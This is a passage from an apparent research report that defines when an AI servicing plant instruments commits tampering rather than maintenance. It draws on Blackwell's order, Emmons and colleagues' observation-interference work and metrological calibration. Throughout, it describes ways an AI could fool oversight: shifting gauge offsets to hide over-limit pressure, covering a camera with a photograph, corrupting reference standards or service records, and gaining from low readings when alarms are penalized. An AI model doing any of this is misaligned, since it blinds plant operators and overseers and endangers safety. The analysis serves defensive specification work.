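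### Returning an instrument to its nominal value

The range for b suggests a more general rule, that the AI may always return Θ to its nominal value. If the nominal value comes from the data sheet, the rule does not preserve any error the gauge had when it was installed. For the plant's gauges, the data sheet would give an offset of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, meaning that the reading rises by 1 when the pressure rises by 1 bar. The AI could then correct any amount of drift.

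In case D the new gauge reports megapascals, so its sensitivity is 0.1 and the rule forbids it. The rule would still forbid the gauge if the AI also lowered the alarm's threshold from 10.0 to 1.0, even though the alarm would then sound at the same pressures as before. The designers could instead apply the rule to the alarm, defining its nominal behaviour as sounding above 10.0 bar. That version would forbid D with the old threshold and permit it with the new one. But a display of 1.04 would mislead an operator who reads the gauge directly and expects bar. The choice between the two versions depends on which output the designers meant people to rely on. If they had listed only the offset, D would pass without any change to the alarm, because the new gauge has an offset of zero.

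Better instruments may fall outside the range the designers specified. Suppose the noise in the old gauge has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar and a new model has 0.02. A rule that requires the nominal 0.1 forbids the better gauge. The designers can write "at most 0.1" instead, because they know that less noise is better. But suppose the new gauge works out the pressure from the frequency of a vibrating element and corrects the result for temperature. The temperature coefficient has no nominal value, since the old gauge had no such parameter. A rule that forbids everything unlisted prevents the AI from installing the new gauge until the designers extend the list, while a rule that permits everything unlisted allows the AI to choose a coefficient that hides high pressures on hot days.

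Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, contains a toy problem of this kind. The reward matches the intended goal as long as certain variables in the environment stay at zero. In the first phase of training, limits on the agent's actions keep them at zero. Later the agent can do more, and it can get reward more easily by making some of these variables nonzero than by achieving the goal. Designers who watched only the first phase would see a perfect match and have no reason to include those variables in their intended range.

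The remaining cases depend on how the designers draw the range. Wiping the lens in case A lowers the error rate to 10%, which is fine if the range goes up to 10%. If the range stops at 5% and scratches prevent the camera from doing better, the cleaning counts as tampering under the definition, because the AI has changed Θ and Θ is still outside I. One could amend the rule to let the AI service an out-of-range instrument if this brings the instrument closer to the range. The meaning of "closer" is clear for a single offset, but retuning the detector in case H raises misses and lowers false alarms, so neither setting is closer until someone has weighed the two errors. The retuning is permitted if the range allows 10% misses and 20% false alarms, but not if it allows only 8% misses. Letting the range settle case H is reasonable, since the plant's owners bear the consequences of both errors.

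In G, a separate range for each gauge permits every adjustment. A range of 0.1 bar for the offset of the ten-gauge average forbids the final state, in which that offset is −0.3 bar. The AI could still correct all ten gauges by alternating between high and low ones, which keeps the average within 0.06 bar of the true value. But to set this range, the designers would have to realize beforehand that the operator uses the average.

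### Two ways for intent to enter

Designers can use their intent to set the numbers in a specification, or the specification can refer to their intent directly. In the first case, the designers write down that b must stay within 0.1 of zero and have no further role. In the second, the specification says that b must stay within whatever range the designers intend for this gauge in these circumstances, so anyone applying it has to find out what they intend each time.

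The second version handles the vibrating gauge better, because one can ask the designers about it. But the world model must then describe the designers and how their answers relate to what they mean. The AI receives those answers as messages and approvals, and it may be able to influence this evidence.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a design of this type for reward functions, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and user data as evidence about it. Under their assumptions, such an agent has no reason to influence the data except to make it more informative. However, it needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each user response for each possible intention. The agent can't learn this function from data because it never observes the intention, so the designers have to specify it. One standard choice assumes that users act roughly rationally towards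 their goals, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe data the agent has corrupted. An agent that consults the designers each time therefore still depends on a likelihood function they specified in advance.

It is debatable whether the first version appeals to intent. The argument that it doesn't is that a verifier can check whether b lies within 0.1 of zero without knowing who chose the number or why. The pressure limit of 10.0 bar also reflects what people wanted, and nobody considers it informal for that reason. If it were informal, every other safety specification would be too.

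The formula arguably still depends on the designers' intent, because it covers only one parameter of one gauge. It doesn't define tampering in general, so somebody has to consult the designers again about the next instrument. It also includes no reason why the number should be 0.1 and not 0.7. Sometimes physics provides one. If the tank is safe up to 10.5 bar and the alarm must sound before that, the offset must not fall below −0.5, whatever the designers had in mind. But someone still had to decide that the alarm's purpose was to protect the tank.

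Both arguments seem right, but about different things. If a specification states the range, it doesn't have to refer to the designers' intent, and a proof can use the range like any other constraint. But a general definition of tampering as departure from the intended range depends on intent, because there is no other way to obtain the range for a new instrument. This limitation is tolerable in a plant with a fixed set of gauges, but more serious where an AI system is expected to improve the instruments.

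### When the written range is wrong

Suppose the designers mean to allow 0.1 bar either side of zero, but someone types −1.0 as the lower bound. In case C the offset moves to −0.6, which the written range permits, so a proof that the AI complies with the range is valid. The AI has still tampered if the designers' intent defines tampering, but not if the written numbers do.

Everitt et al. distinguish reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that computes its reward, from reward gaming, in which it exploits a mistake in that process. If we judge by the written range, the AI in case C has exploited a mistake in the range. The typing error therefore changes the classification from tampering to gaming, although the alarm still goes off 0.6 bar too late.

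An AI that treated the written range as evidence of what the designers wanted might notice a mistake in it. But it might also convince itself that they would have wanted a wider range when the written one was correct. A safer rule would let the AI use inferred intent to narrow the range but never to widen it. If the written range were too narrow, some maintenance would then be delayed until a person changed it. If it were too wide, it would do harm only where the AI failed to notice the mistake.

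Changing the range can itself be maintenance or tampering. If the monitor reads the range from a file, for example, editing that file adjusts an instrument. The intended-RF conditions help because they protect the route a person uses to correct a wrong value. But in the grid the user's correction is right by construction, and Kumar and colleagues also assume that designers supply accurate feedback, to study tampering separately. An engineer who resets a range using service logs that the AI wrote can't make that assumption.

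## Maintenance as whatever leaves the observer better informed

Designers who define tampering by an intended range have to write a new range for every new instrument. An alternative is to count an act as maintenance if it makes the readings more informative to an observer about the measured quantity, and as tampering if it makes them less informative. This would let an AI system install a better gauge that the designers never thought of. The definition requires a precise meaning for "more informative", which statisticians have had since the early 1950s.

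### Blackwell's order

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defined an experiment as a procedure whose result depends, perhaps with some randomness, on an unknown state. A gauge reading is an experiment in this sense. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever decision a statistician faces, she can achieve with the first any expected loss that she could achieve with the second. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever someone who doesn't know the state can produce the second result from the first by adding noise or discarding detail. He also proved the converse for cases with only two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended the equivalence to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

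*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) calls the less informative signal a garbling of the other. A matrix κ lists the probability of each output for each state, and κ₁ is a garbling of κ₂ if κ₁ = λκ₂ for some matrix λ of probabilities. Nobody has a reason to prefer κ₁, because anyone with κ₂ can pass its output through λ and then decide as they would with κ₁. If there are finitely many outputs, a verifier can look for λ by solving linear equations and checking that the solutions are probabilities.

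In case A the AI wipes a fouled lens, and the camera's error rate falls from 30% to 10%. Assume that each camera makes errors equally often whether the valve is open or closed. Someone with the clean camera could imitate the fouled one by flipping each report with a probability of 25%. The flipped reports would be wrong this often:

0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3.

The reverse is impossible. Suppose someone with the fouled camera reports "open" with probability p when it shows an open valve and with probability q when it shows a closed one. To match the clean camera, they need

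0.7p + 0.3q = 0.9 and 0.3p + 0.7q = 0.1.

The only solution is p = 1.5 and q = −0.5, which aren't probabilities, so wiping the lens makes the camera strictly more informative.

The vibrating gauge that caused trouble for the intended range also passes if it differs only in being less noisy. If both gauges have normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar for the old one and 0.02 bar for the new one, adding noise of about 0.098 bar to the new gauge's readings imitates the old gauge. The order also gives the correct result in case E, because anyone with a working camera could produce the same image by ignoring the valve and showing the photograph.

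### Case H has no answer in the order

The retuned detector in case H misses 10% of violations instead of 5%, and gives false alarms in 5% of safe checks instead of 20%. Suppose someone with the old tuning passes on each alarm with probability p and raises an alarm of their own, when the detector is silent, with probability q. To match the new tuning, they need

0.95p + 0.05q = 0.90 and 0.20p + 0.80q = 0.05.

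This gives p ≈ 0.96 and q ≈ −0.18. To produce the old tuning from the new one, they need

0.90p + 0.10q = 0.95 and 0.05p + 0.95q = 0.20,

which gives p ≈ 1.04 and q ≈ 0.16. Each pair contains a number that can't be a probability, so neither tuning is more informative.

An observer's beliefs after each signal show why. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a more informative signal spreads these beliefs further apart. If the chance of a violation starts at 50%, silence under the old tuning lowers it to about 6% and an alarm raises it to 83%. Under the new tuning the figures are 10% and 95%. The old tuning is better for someone who has to rely on silence, and the new one for someone who has to act on an alarm. Blackwell's 1951 paper gives an exact test for two states and two outcomes, by which one signal is at least as informative as another when its pair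 of beliefs encloses the other's.

A rule based on this order needs a policy for such pairs. If it forbids only changes that lose information, the AI may retune the detector as it likes. If it permits only changes that leave the signal at least as informative, the AI may neither retune the detector nor reverse somebody else's retuning. Blackwell's order can't replace the owners' choice between one missed violation and 297 false alarms.

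### Interference by an assistant

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, use Blackwell's order to define when an AI assistant interferes with what a person observes. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it. In the partially observable version, each of them may see only part of the state. The definition reads:

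An action interferes with observations if another action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the person a more informative signal about the state.

The second action must be more informative no matter what the person does at the same time. Emmons and his co-authors require both actions to have the same effect on state and reward because an assistant sometimes has to trade information against getting the job done. A policy interferes at the action level if it might take an interfering action after at least one history.

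The comparison is with the assistant's other options rather than with the instrument's earlier state, so doing nothing can count as interference. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant knows that a door is locked and could show the person this by visibly trying it, without changing anything. Not trying the door then counts as interference, at least under the policy-level definition described below. Similarly, if both tunings in case H are thresholds on a detector's raw vibration score, an AI that could publish that score but passes on only alarms would interfere under either tuning.

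In the example closest to maintenance, an assistant installs CUDA, a software package for programming graphics processors, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it gives −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5. The assistant's best policy is therefore to switch logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant with no private information never has to interfere at the action level to achieve the best result.

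### Hiding the wrong versions

This changes when the assistant has private information. In another example, a person asks for a list of up to ten available CUDA versions. Only some are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant can see which. The assistant can hide any versions from the list before she picks one, and both get a reward of 1 if her choice is available and compatible.

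The assistant should hide every incompatible version, so that any version the person chooses will work. But hiding a version is interference at the action level, because anyone can derive the shortened list from the full list but can't recover the full list from the shortened one alone. The assistant can avoid interfering only by hiding nothing, and then the person may choose a version that doesn't work. Every optimal pair of policies in this game therefore has the assistant interfering at the action level.

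The action-level definition counts hiding the incompatible versions as interference, even though the person ends up knowing more, because it leaves out the assistant's reason for hiding them. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a policy-level definition, which assumes the person knows the assistant's policy. A policy interferes at this level if, at some time step, another policy with the same effect on state and reward would make the person's next observation more informative. Someone who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, so hiding them is not interference at the policy level.

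Every partially observable assistance game provably has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level. A person who receives more information than she needs can add the noise herself and act as she would have without the extra information, so replacing an interfering policy with a more informative one doesn't reduce the expected reward. The proof uses an optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the state, which rules out an endless series of ever more informative policies.

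Such a policy may still overwrite an instrument. Suppose a person sees a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better information could replace that number with its own estimate of the temperature. Each replacement interferes at the action level, but the policy as a whole leaves her better informed. An AI in the plant could likewise disconnect a poor gauge and display its own estimate of the pressure. That may help an operator, but a monitor meant to check the AI would then depend on the AI's own estimate.

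The assistant doesn't need to hide versions if it can tell the person which ones work. With unlimited communication from assistant to person, some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference at the action level. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

### Questions, mistakes and a simulation

The policy-level theorem assumes that the person responds optimally. Emmons and colleagues describe two situations in which the assistant has a reason to interfere because the person does not respond optimally.

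One reason an assistant might alter what a person sees is to learn what she wants. Suppose she chooses between two computing nodes, and the assistant will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a node is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand. If both nodes are ordinary, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics node and see whether she picks it. The right kind of node is worth 10 in the later choice, whereas the first choice is worth at most 1. She could make this unnecessary by agreeing on a code with the assistant, such as picking the first node to mean "graphics", but then she would sometimes have to give up the brand she prefers. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't remove its incentive to alter what she sees, but letting them both send messages does. An alarm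 drill is similar, since a technician sends a false signal to find out how people will respond.

The other reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person chooses between two command flags, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7. The full manual states the exact values, while a summary says only which flag is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses each flag with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected value, so she errs more often when the values are close. With the manual she averages about 3.86, because she often errs when the better flag is worth only 1. With the summary she always treats the better flag as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, and she averages about 3.93. Withholding the manual therefore helps her, even though it interferes at both levels.

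Emmons and colleagues ran an experiment that combines private information with mistakes, using 30,000 simulated trials for each setting. Each of five products has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and may hide up to four products from her. She then picks among the visible products by the attribute she sees, with varying accuracy.

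When the assistant knew the second attribute of two products and the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which amounts to making the choice for her. As her choices became more accurate, hiding products did more harm because it discarded what she knew. When the assistant had no private information, hiding each additional product lowered the payoff, and it had more reason to hide products as it knew more.

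The extremes can be calculated by hand for an assistant that knows two attributes. If the person chooses at random, the expected payoff is 1.00 with nothing hidden and 1.21 with four products hidden. If she always picks the best visible product, it is 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with one hidden and 1.21 with four. The gain from hiding one product is small and depends on her inferring nothing from what is missing. The simulation shows that the incentives exist in this game, but it involved no human subjects.

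These results imply that banning all interference at the action level would sometimes make a well-intentioned assistant less useful. They all concern an assistant that shares the person's goals, but the definitions apply to any assistant.

Emmons and his co-authors list three shortcomings in an appendix and consider them minor because they don't affect the results.

- The definitions ignore what the person already knows. If she has seen which version of Linux a machine runs, hiding it a second time may still count as interference. Conversely, an action that hides something new may pass because every alternative leaves out a fact she already knows.
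- They compare single actions. An action may be less informative than a random mixture of two others without being less informative than either.
- They consider everything the person could do, including things that would never make sense for her, so a silly option can change the verdict.

The first of these matters for case F. If the pressure is steady and the operator has just read it, an hour without the gauge may make no difference to her, but the bench test could still count as interference under the definition.

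### The adjustment in case C passes

Emmons and colleagues don't discuss gauges or calibration. The verdicts on the plant's cases and the difficulties that follow come from this report's application of their definitions.

In both B and C the AI lowers every reading by 0.6. Anyone who knows this can convert the new readings to the old ones by adding 0.6, or the old to the new by subtracting it, so the two signals are equally informative. Rauh and colleagues state the general rule that two signals are equivalent if they differ only by a reversible change to the output. By this measure, neither the repair in B nor the tampering in C changes how well informed the observer is, and the same is true of each adjustment in G.

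The megapascal gauge in case D passes because a reader can multiply by ten to get bar. It would fail only if it lost detail. If it showed only one decimal place, for example, a reading of 1.0 could mean anything from 9.5 to 10.5 bar.

The problem is more obvious with a clean camera whose "open" and "closed" labels have been swapped. It is wrong 90% of the time, but it is exactly as informative as it was before the swap, and more informative than the fouled camera, which is wrong only 30% of the time.

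These verdicts are correct for the observer that Blackwell's theorem assumes. According to Rauh and colleagues, that observer knows the exact probabilities with which each signal responds to the state and uses the best decision rule for that signal. Emmons and colleagues likewise prove that a person who knows the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes, which is why they call it interference and not deception. The plant's alarm does not meet these assumptions, because it compares a number with 10.0 and is not programmed to add 0.6.

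They also describe a person who takes observations at face value, for instance by treating a thermometer reading of 37 degrees as a temperature of 37. Formally, her policy is a best response to some assistant policy that doesn't interfere at the action level. But shifting a scale isn't interference, so a person who reads 36.4 as 37 could also satisfy the formal condition if the game includes a way to shift the thermometer by 0.6. Neither this condition nor Blackwell's order fixes the zero of a scale.

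Whitmeyer (2023) shows in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* that more information can also harm a person who is only slightly wrong about what it means. In his example, acting yields 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, and doing nothing yields 0, so acting is worthwhile only if the probability of the good state exceeds 60%. A person starts at 50% and receives a signal that should raise her to about 56%. If she overreacts and moves to 62.5%, she acts and loses almost 1.9 on average. Without the signal, she would have done nothing and lost nothing.

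Caution doesn't solve this. Suppose she shifts her beliefs only half as far as she should after every signal. In Whitmeyer's example, her payoff averages 5 with one signal and about 4.6 with a strictly more informative one, because she fails to act on a moderately encouraging result. He proves that among rules that distort correct beliefs in a fixed way, only correct updating ensures that more information never hurts and is sometimes worth having. An operator who only half trusts a new gauge could therefore do worse with it than with the old one, even if the new one is more informative.

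### When the change outlasts the act

Another difficulty arises even for an ideal observer. In Emmons and colleagues' model, what the person observes depends on the new state and on the actions taken in that step. An assistant that hides a list entry affects one observation directly. But an offset persists after the AI has finished turning the screw, so it has to be part of the state. Turning the screw and leaving it alone therefore lead to different states, and the definition never compares them because it only compares actions with "the same effect on the state".

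The same applies to dirt on the lens, the photograph in front of the camera, a new gauge and the detector's stored settings. Read literally, the clause about the state excludes almost all the cases that a rule for an AI technician is supposed to decide. Case F could be an exception if the whole bench test fits into one time step and leaves the gauge unchanged.

One amendment is to require the same effect only on task-relevant features, such as the pressure and the valve's position. Someone then has to choose those features, as was also necessary for the intended range, and the choice can change how two instruments rank. Rauh and colleagues construct an example with three states, which here could be low, normal and high pressure. Two detectors always respond to high pressure, and each responds in a third of all other checks. If the only feature is whether the pressure is high, they are equally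 informative, and replacing one with the other is neutral. But the first detector responds equally often to low and normal pressure, while the second never responds to low pressure and responds to normal pressure two-thirds of the time. Once low and normal pressure count as different, neither detector is more informative overall, although in one decision problem the first earns an average of 1/2 and the second 3/8.

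If the modellers leave the offset out of the features, they also need a probability for it. The gauge's reading at 9.8 bar depends on the offset, so "the distribution of readings at 9.8 bar" is undefined until they say how often gauges have one. Finally, they have to decide how many later readings to include, because an adjustment affects all of them. During the hour it takes, the bench test in F loses information about the pressure. Over a longer period, it may be incomparable with leaving the gauge in service, since the operator loses an hour of readings but can interpret the later ones better if she receives the result. If a controller reads the same gauge, the longer period also brings back the original difficulty, because re-zeroing the gauge will then change the pressure too.

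### The plant at the policy level

Suppose the modellers make these choices and consider only the next reading and the pressure, which is either 9.8 or 10.4 bar. As before, the gauge has an offset of 0.6 bar in 5% of checks, independently of the pressure, and noise is negligible. If the AI leaves the gauge alone, the gauge shows a pressure of 9.8 as 9.8 in 95% of checks and as 10.4 in the rest, and it shows a pressure of 10.4 as 10.4 in 95% of checks and as 11.0 in the rest.

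If an AI tests the gauge and removes only real offsets, every reading equals the pressure. This is strictly more informative than leaving the gauge alone, so the repair in B counts as beneficial under the policy-level definition. If an AI instead re-zeroes the gauge at every reading of 10.4, a pressure of 9.8 always reads as 9.8, but a pressure of 10.4 also reads as 9.8 in 95% of checks. Anyone could produce these readings from the untouched ones by replacing each 10.4 with 9.8, so the policy interferes, even though most of its individual adjustments are proper repairs.

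So the policy-level definition, unlike the action-level one, can distinguish testing first from re-zeroing blindly. But it also permits a much worse policy. An AI that knows the pressure and the offset could adjust the gauge to show 10.4 when the pressure is 9.8, and 9.8 when it is 10.4. A reader who knows this policy learns the pressure exactly, but the alarm sounds when the tank is within its limit and stays silent when it isn't.

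### Fixing how readers interpret the number

One repair is to measure information relative to what a particular reader can do with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of prediction rules available to an observer. Each rule f turns a reading y into a probability distribution over the measured quantity. In the notation used here,

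H_V(X | Y) = the smallest average of −log f[y](x) over all rules f in V, and

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y),

where H_V(X) is the corresponding value when the observer has no reading. The information is the improvement in her best available prediction. Unlike ordinary information, it can increase through processing alone. Their example is an encrypted message, which tells a reader without unlimited computing power almost nothing until somebody decrypts it. In the plant, a program that converts megapascals to bar before the number reaches the alarm would create usable information in the same way.

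But this catches case C only if V is very small. Xu and colleagues use the best rule in V, so if V contains every linear rule, it contains one that adds 0.6 and one that multiplies by ten, and C and D would be neutral again. V should contain only the rule the reader actually follows, such as treating the reading as the pressure in bar.

Even then, their framework requires that the observer be able to ignore the reading, so usable information never falls below zero and a misleading gauge counts as no worse than a disconnected one. A version for single observations can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the input. Suppose an operator estimates a 1% chance that a tank is over its limit, and a silent alarm lowers her estimate to 0.1%. In case C, the tank is over its limit and the alarm is silent,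 so the signal's value is log₂(0.001/0.01), or about −3.3 bits.

This repair requires someone to specify each reader's rule. That is easy for the alarm, because a verifier can inspect its program, but the specification must then also restrict how the AI may change that program. An operator's rule is a convention about what the display means, so specifying it again depends on the designers' intent. If the rule is "the pressure equals the reading", the criterion also becomes close to accuracy at face value, which depends on the true pressure.

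### Requiring notice of every change

The other repair is to require the AI to announce every change to everyone who uses the instrument, which makes real readers more like the ideal one. If the AI notifies the alarm program that it has lowered the readings by 0.6, the program can add 0.6 back, and the change in case C no longer hides anything. In case D, a notice of the new unit would let the program multiply the readings by ten.

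This assumes that the notices are true and complete, that they reach every reader, including programs, and that each reader can act on them. The optimal assistants in Emmons and colleagues' theorems have no reason to send a false message because they share the person's goals, but a safety specification can't assume shared goals.

True notices also remove the benefit of the repair. "I lowered the readings by 0.6" is true in both B and C. A reader who undoes the change gets 10.4 again in both cases and knows only what she knew before. To benefit from the repair in B, she needs to be told that the gauge used to read 0.6 too high and no longer does. That message is true in B but false in C, and she would have to compare the gauge with something whose value she already trusts to check it.

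## Accuracy checked against a reference standard

Metrologists routinely compare instruments with things whose values they already trust, and their practice suggests a definition:

An act on an instrument is maintenance if afterwards its readings agree with known values, within a stated tolerance, over its working range.

Under this definition, an act is tampering if it leaves the readings outside the tolerance. Designers no longer have to list an instrument's parameters, because only the readings matter. An AI could therefore install the vibrating gauge even if nobody had foreseen its temperature coefficient. The definition also fixes the zero of the scale, which Blackwell's order does not. The difficulty with the definition is that it relies on "known values".

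### What metrologists say about true values

OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) contains the usual wording for the terms involved. OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which republishes JCGM's vocabulary. It warns against confusing calibration with adjustment, which people often mistakenly call "self-calibration". Three further definitions matter here:

- Metrological traceability means that a documented series of calibrations, with no gaps, links a result to a reference. Each calibration in the series adds some uncertainty.
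- A true quantity value is a value "consistent with the definition of a quantity".
- A maximum permissible error is the largest error, relative to a known reference value, that a specification or regulation allows. The definition above calls this a tolerance, although OIML advises against using that word for it.

The vocabulary doesn't claim that anyone can know a true value. In what OIML calls the Error Approach, a quantity has a single true value, which nobody can know in practice. In the Uncertainty Approach, no definition of a quantity is detailed enough to single out one value, so a set of values is true, and this set can't be known even in principle. Other approaches don't use true values, and results are checked only for compatibility, meaning that they differ by no more than their uncertainties would explain. The vocabulary doesn't choose between these approaches.

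JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes measurement as a process that estimates a true value by comparison with a standard, and it defines uncertainty as the doubt that remains afterwards about that value. According to OIML, an earlier version of the guide described the word "true" as redundant.

So "known values" can't mean known true values, but it can mean reference values. OIML defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value. The error is known if the reference value comes from a standard with negligible uncertainty, but unknown if the reference value is the true value.

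### The condition as a formula

Let R be the working range, ε the tolerance and Θ′ the instrument condition after the act. Let z stand for surroundings that affect the readings, such as temperature, and Z for the surroundings in which the instrument is supposed to work. If ȳ(x, z, Θ′) is the average reading at a true pressure of x, the condition is

|ȳ(x, z, Θ′) − x| ≤ ε for every x in R and every z in Z.

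Without z, a gauge could pass at 20 °C and still read too low at high pressures on hot days. Because an average doesn't show noise, a full specification would also limit how widely the readings scatter. For the plant's gauges, suppose R runs from 0 to 12 bar and ε is 0.1.

Case B is maintenance because the offset goes from 0.6 to 0. Case C is tampering because the offset ends at −0.6, six times the tolerance.

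The verdict in case D depends on what counts as a reading. OIML defines a quantity value as a number together with a reference, such as a unit. By that definition, 1.04 megapascals and 10.4 bar are the same value, and the new gauge is accurate. But the alarm receives only the number. Since the alarm is also an instrument, the specification can require it to sound whenever the pressure is above 10.1 bar and stay silent whenever it is below 9.9 bar. The replacement then fails until someone converts the number or changes the alarm's threshold. A specification therefore has to apply the condition to every device whose output people or programs rely on.

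In case H the detector answers yes or no, so the tolerance has to be a pair of error rates. Chemists already use such pairs. OIML defines a detection limit by the probabilities of wrongly reporting a substance as absent and of wrongly reporting it as present. It adds that IUPAC, the international union of chemists, recommends a default of 0.05 for each. Neither tuning passes by that default, because the old one gives false alarms in 20% of safe checks and the new one misses 10% of violations. Switching from either tuning to the other would then be tampering. If the owners allow 10% misses and 20% false alarms, both tunings pass. A reference standard can help to measure these rates, but the owners have to decide which rates to accept.

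In case E, the camera with the photograph fails a check done in its usual place, because opening the valve doesn't change the image. It would pass on a test bench without the photograph.

### A check at two pressures

Suppose a technician connects the gauge to a standard that supplies 5.0 and then 10.0 bar. Each value has an uncertainty of 0.05 bar, which here means the actual pressure is within 0.05 bar of that value. She records the gauge's readings before and after the adjustment, and noise is negligible.

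| Gauge | Before, at 5.0 | Before, at 10.0 | After, at 5.0 | After, at 10.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 5.6 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Case C | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Sensitivity 6% too high | 5.3 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

The gauge in B reads 0.6 too high at both pressures, and the adjustment removes the error. The gauge in C has no error before the adjustment. Afterwards, allowing for the standard's uncertainty, its error is between −0.65 and −0.55, which is far outside the tolerance. The last gauge needs a different repair, because lowering all its readings by 0.6 corrects it at 10.0 bar but leaves it 0.3 too low at 5.0 bar.

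Smaller errors can be harder to classify. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the technician observes an error of 0.08. The real error could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.13, so the gauge may or may not be within tolerance. A gauge clearly passes only if its observed error is at most 0.05, and clearly fails only if that error is above 0.15.

Readings taken before adjustment matter because a repair can erase the evidence of tampering. Suppose a technician leaves the gauge accurate in February, the AI makes adjustment C in March, and the technician returns in June. If she re-zeroes the gauge first and records only the result, she writes down 5.0 and 10.0, and her record contains no evidence of C. If she takes readings first, she gets 4.4 and 9.4. She then knows that the gauge was reading 0.6 bar too low and that some of the pressures since February were higher than the log shows. Drift of 0.05 bar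 a month would explain only 0.2 bar of the error, so she should look for another cause.

The earlier readings also support a stricter rule, that an adjustment must match the error the check found. Without this rule, an AI could adjust every accurate gauge to read 0.1 bar too low and stay within the tolerance, and the alarm would not sound until the pressure reached 10.1 bar.

But two test pressures can't establish that the gauge agrees with the reference over the whole range. If the gauge's software never displays more than 10.0, the gauge can read correctly at both pressures while its alarm never sounds. A test at 10.5 bar would reveal the fault. No matter how many pressures the technician tests, her conclusion about the pressures in between depends on a model of how the gauge responds.

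### Agreement with a standard in place of the true pressure

The formula refers to the true pressure x, but the technician sees only the label on the standard. If the label is r, the standard's uncertainty is u, and the gauge connected to it reads y, then the gauge clearly passes at that pressure if

|y − r| ≤ ε − u.

Anyone can evaluate this condition without knowing the true pressure, because all four numbers can be written down.

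A pressure standard can be quite simple. One of OIML's examples of a primary standard determines pressure from separate measurements of force and area. A piston with an area of one square centimetre needs a force of 100 newtons, the weight of about 10.2 kg, to balance 10.0 bar. A plant would more likely own a cheaper working standard, which a laboratory calibrates against a better one, and so on up to a national standard. OIML notes that uncertainty necessarily increases down this chain, and that traceability doesn't rule out mistakes.

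The check works only if the AI can't influence the standard. If the AI makes the standard supply 0.6 bar more than its labelled pressure, the accurate gauge in C shows 5.6 and 10.6 before the adjustment and 5.0 and 10.0 afterwards, exactly as in the record from B. Telling the two cases apart then requires knowing whether the standard is accurate, which the readings alone don't show.

Interfering with the piston would be easy to notice, since the AI would have to add about 0.6 kg. A leaking hose between the standard and the gauge, or an edit to the recorded readings, would be easier to overlook. The specification therefore has to assume that the AI can't affect the standard, the connection or the record. A world model can express this assumption by stating which actions affect which variables, but somebody has to make it true by controlling access.

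### Who checks the standard

The reference standard also has to be checked against something, which has to be checked in turn. The sociologist Harry Collins described a related difficulty, the experimenter's regress, in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing convincing. To decide who was right, physicists had to know which detectors were good. A good detector would register waves of that strength if they existed, but physicists disagreed about whether they did. Collins argued that experiments alone couldn't settle the matter and that physicists closed the debate partly by social means.

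He didn't think every instrument has this problem. He also studied people who built a type of laser. They agreed that a working one could vaporize concrete, so they could tell when they had succeeded. A pressure gauge is more like the laser, because people agree that 10 bar should hold up a certain weight on a piston.

In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), Allan Franklin replied to Collins that scientists can calibrate a detector with a known substitute signal. Weber's critics fed pulses of energy into their bars, and their method of analysis found these pulses better than Weber's method did. But this test assumes that the substitute affects the detector as the real signal would, and Collins thought that assumption could be disputed. The detector in case H raises the same issue. To measure how often it misses violations, engineers would have to push the tank over its limit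 or play back a recording of an overloaded tank's vibration, and the recording may lack the feature the detector relies on.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines how people validated thermometers before they had an established temperature scale. Checking whether mercury expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer already known to be right. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so he preferred air. Agreement didn't prove that the air thermometers were right, but disagreement was a reason to reject mercury. Chang calls the longer process, in which people use a rough standard to develop a better one and then use the better one to correct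 the first, epistemic iteration.

Eran Tal treats calibration as a form of modelling in *Calibration: Modelling the Measurement Process* (2017). On his account, metrologists model how an instrument and its surroundings produce indications, and use the model to work out corrections and uncertainties. Because they can't compare the result with a true value that is independent of all models, they can instead check whether instruments that work on different principles agree within the uncertainties that the models predict.

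### When the AI gains from a low reading

These replies mostly concern scientists who could not adjust every instrument involved. An AI that services the whole plant can adjust all of its instruments, and it benefits from low readings if its training penalizes alarms.

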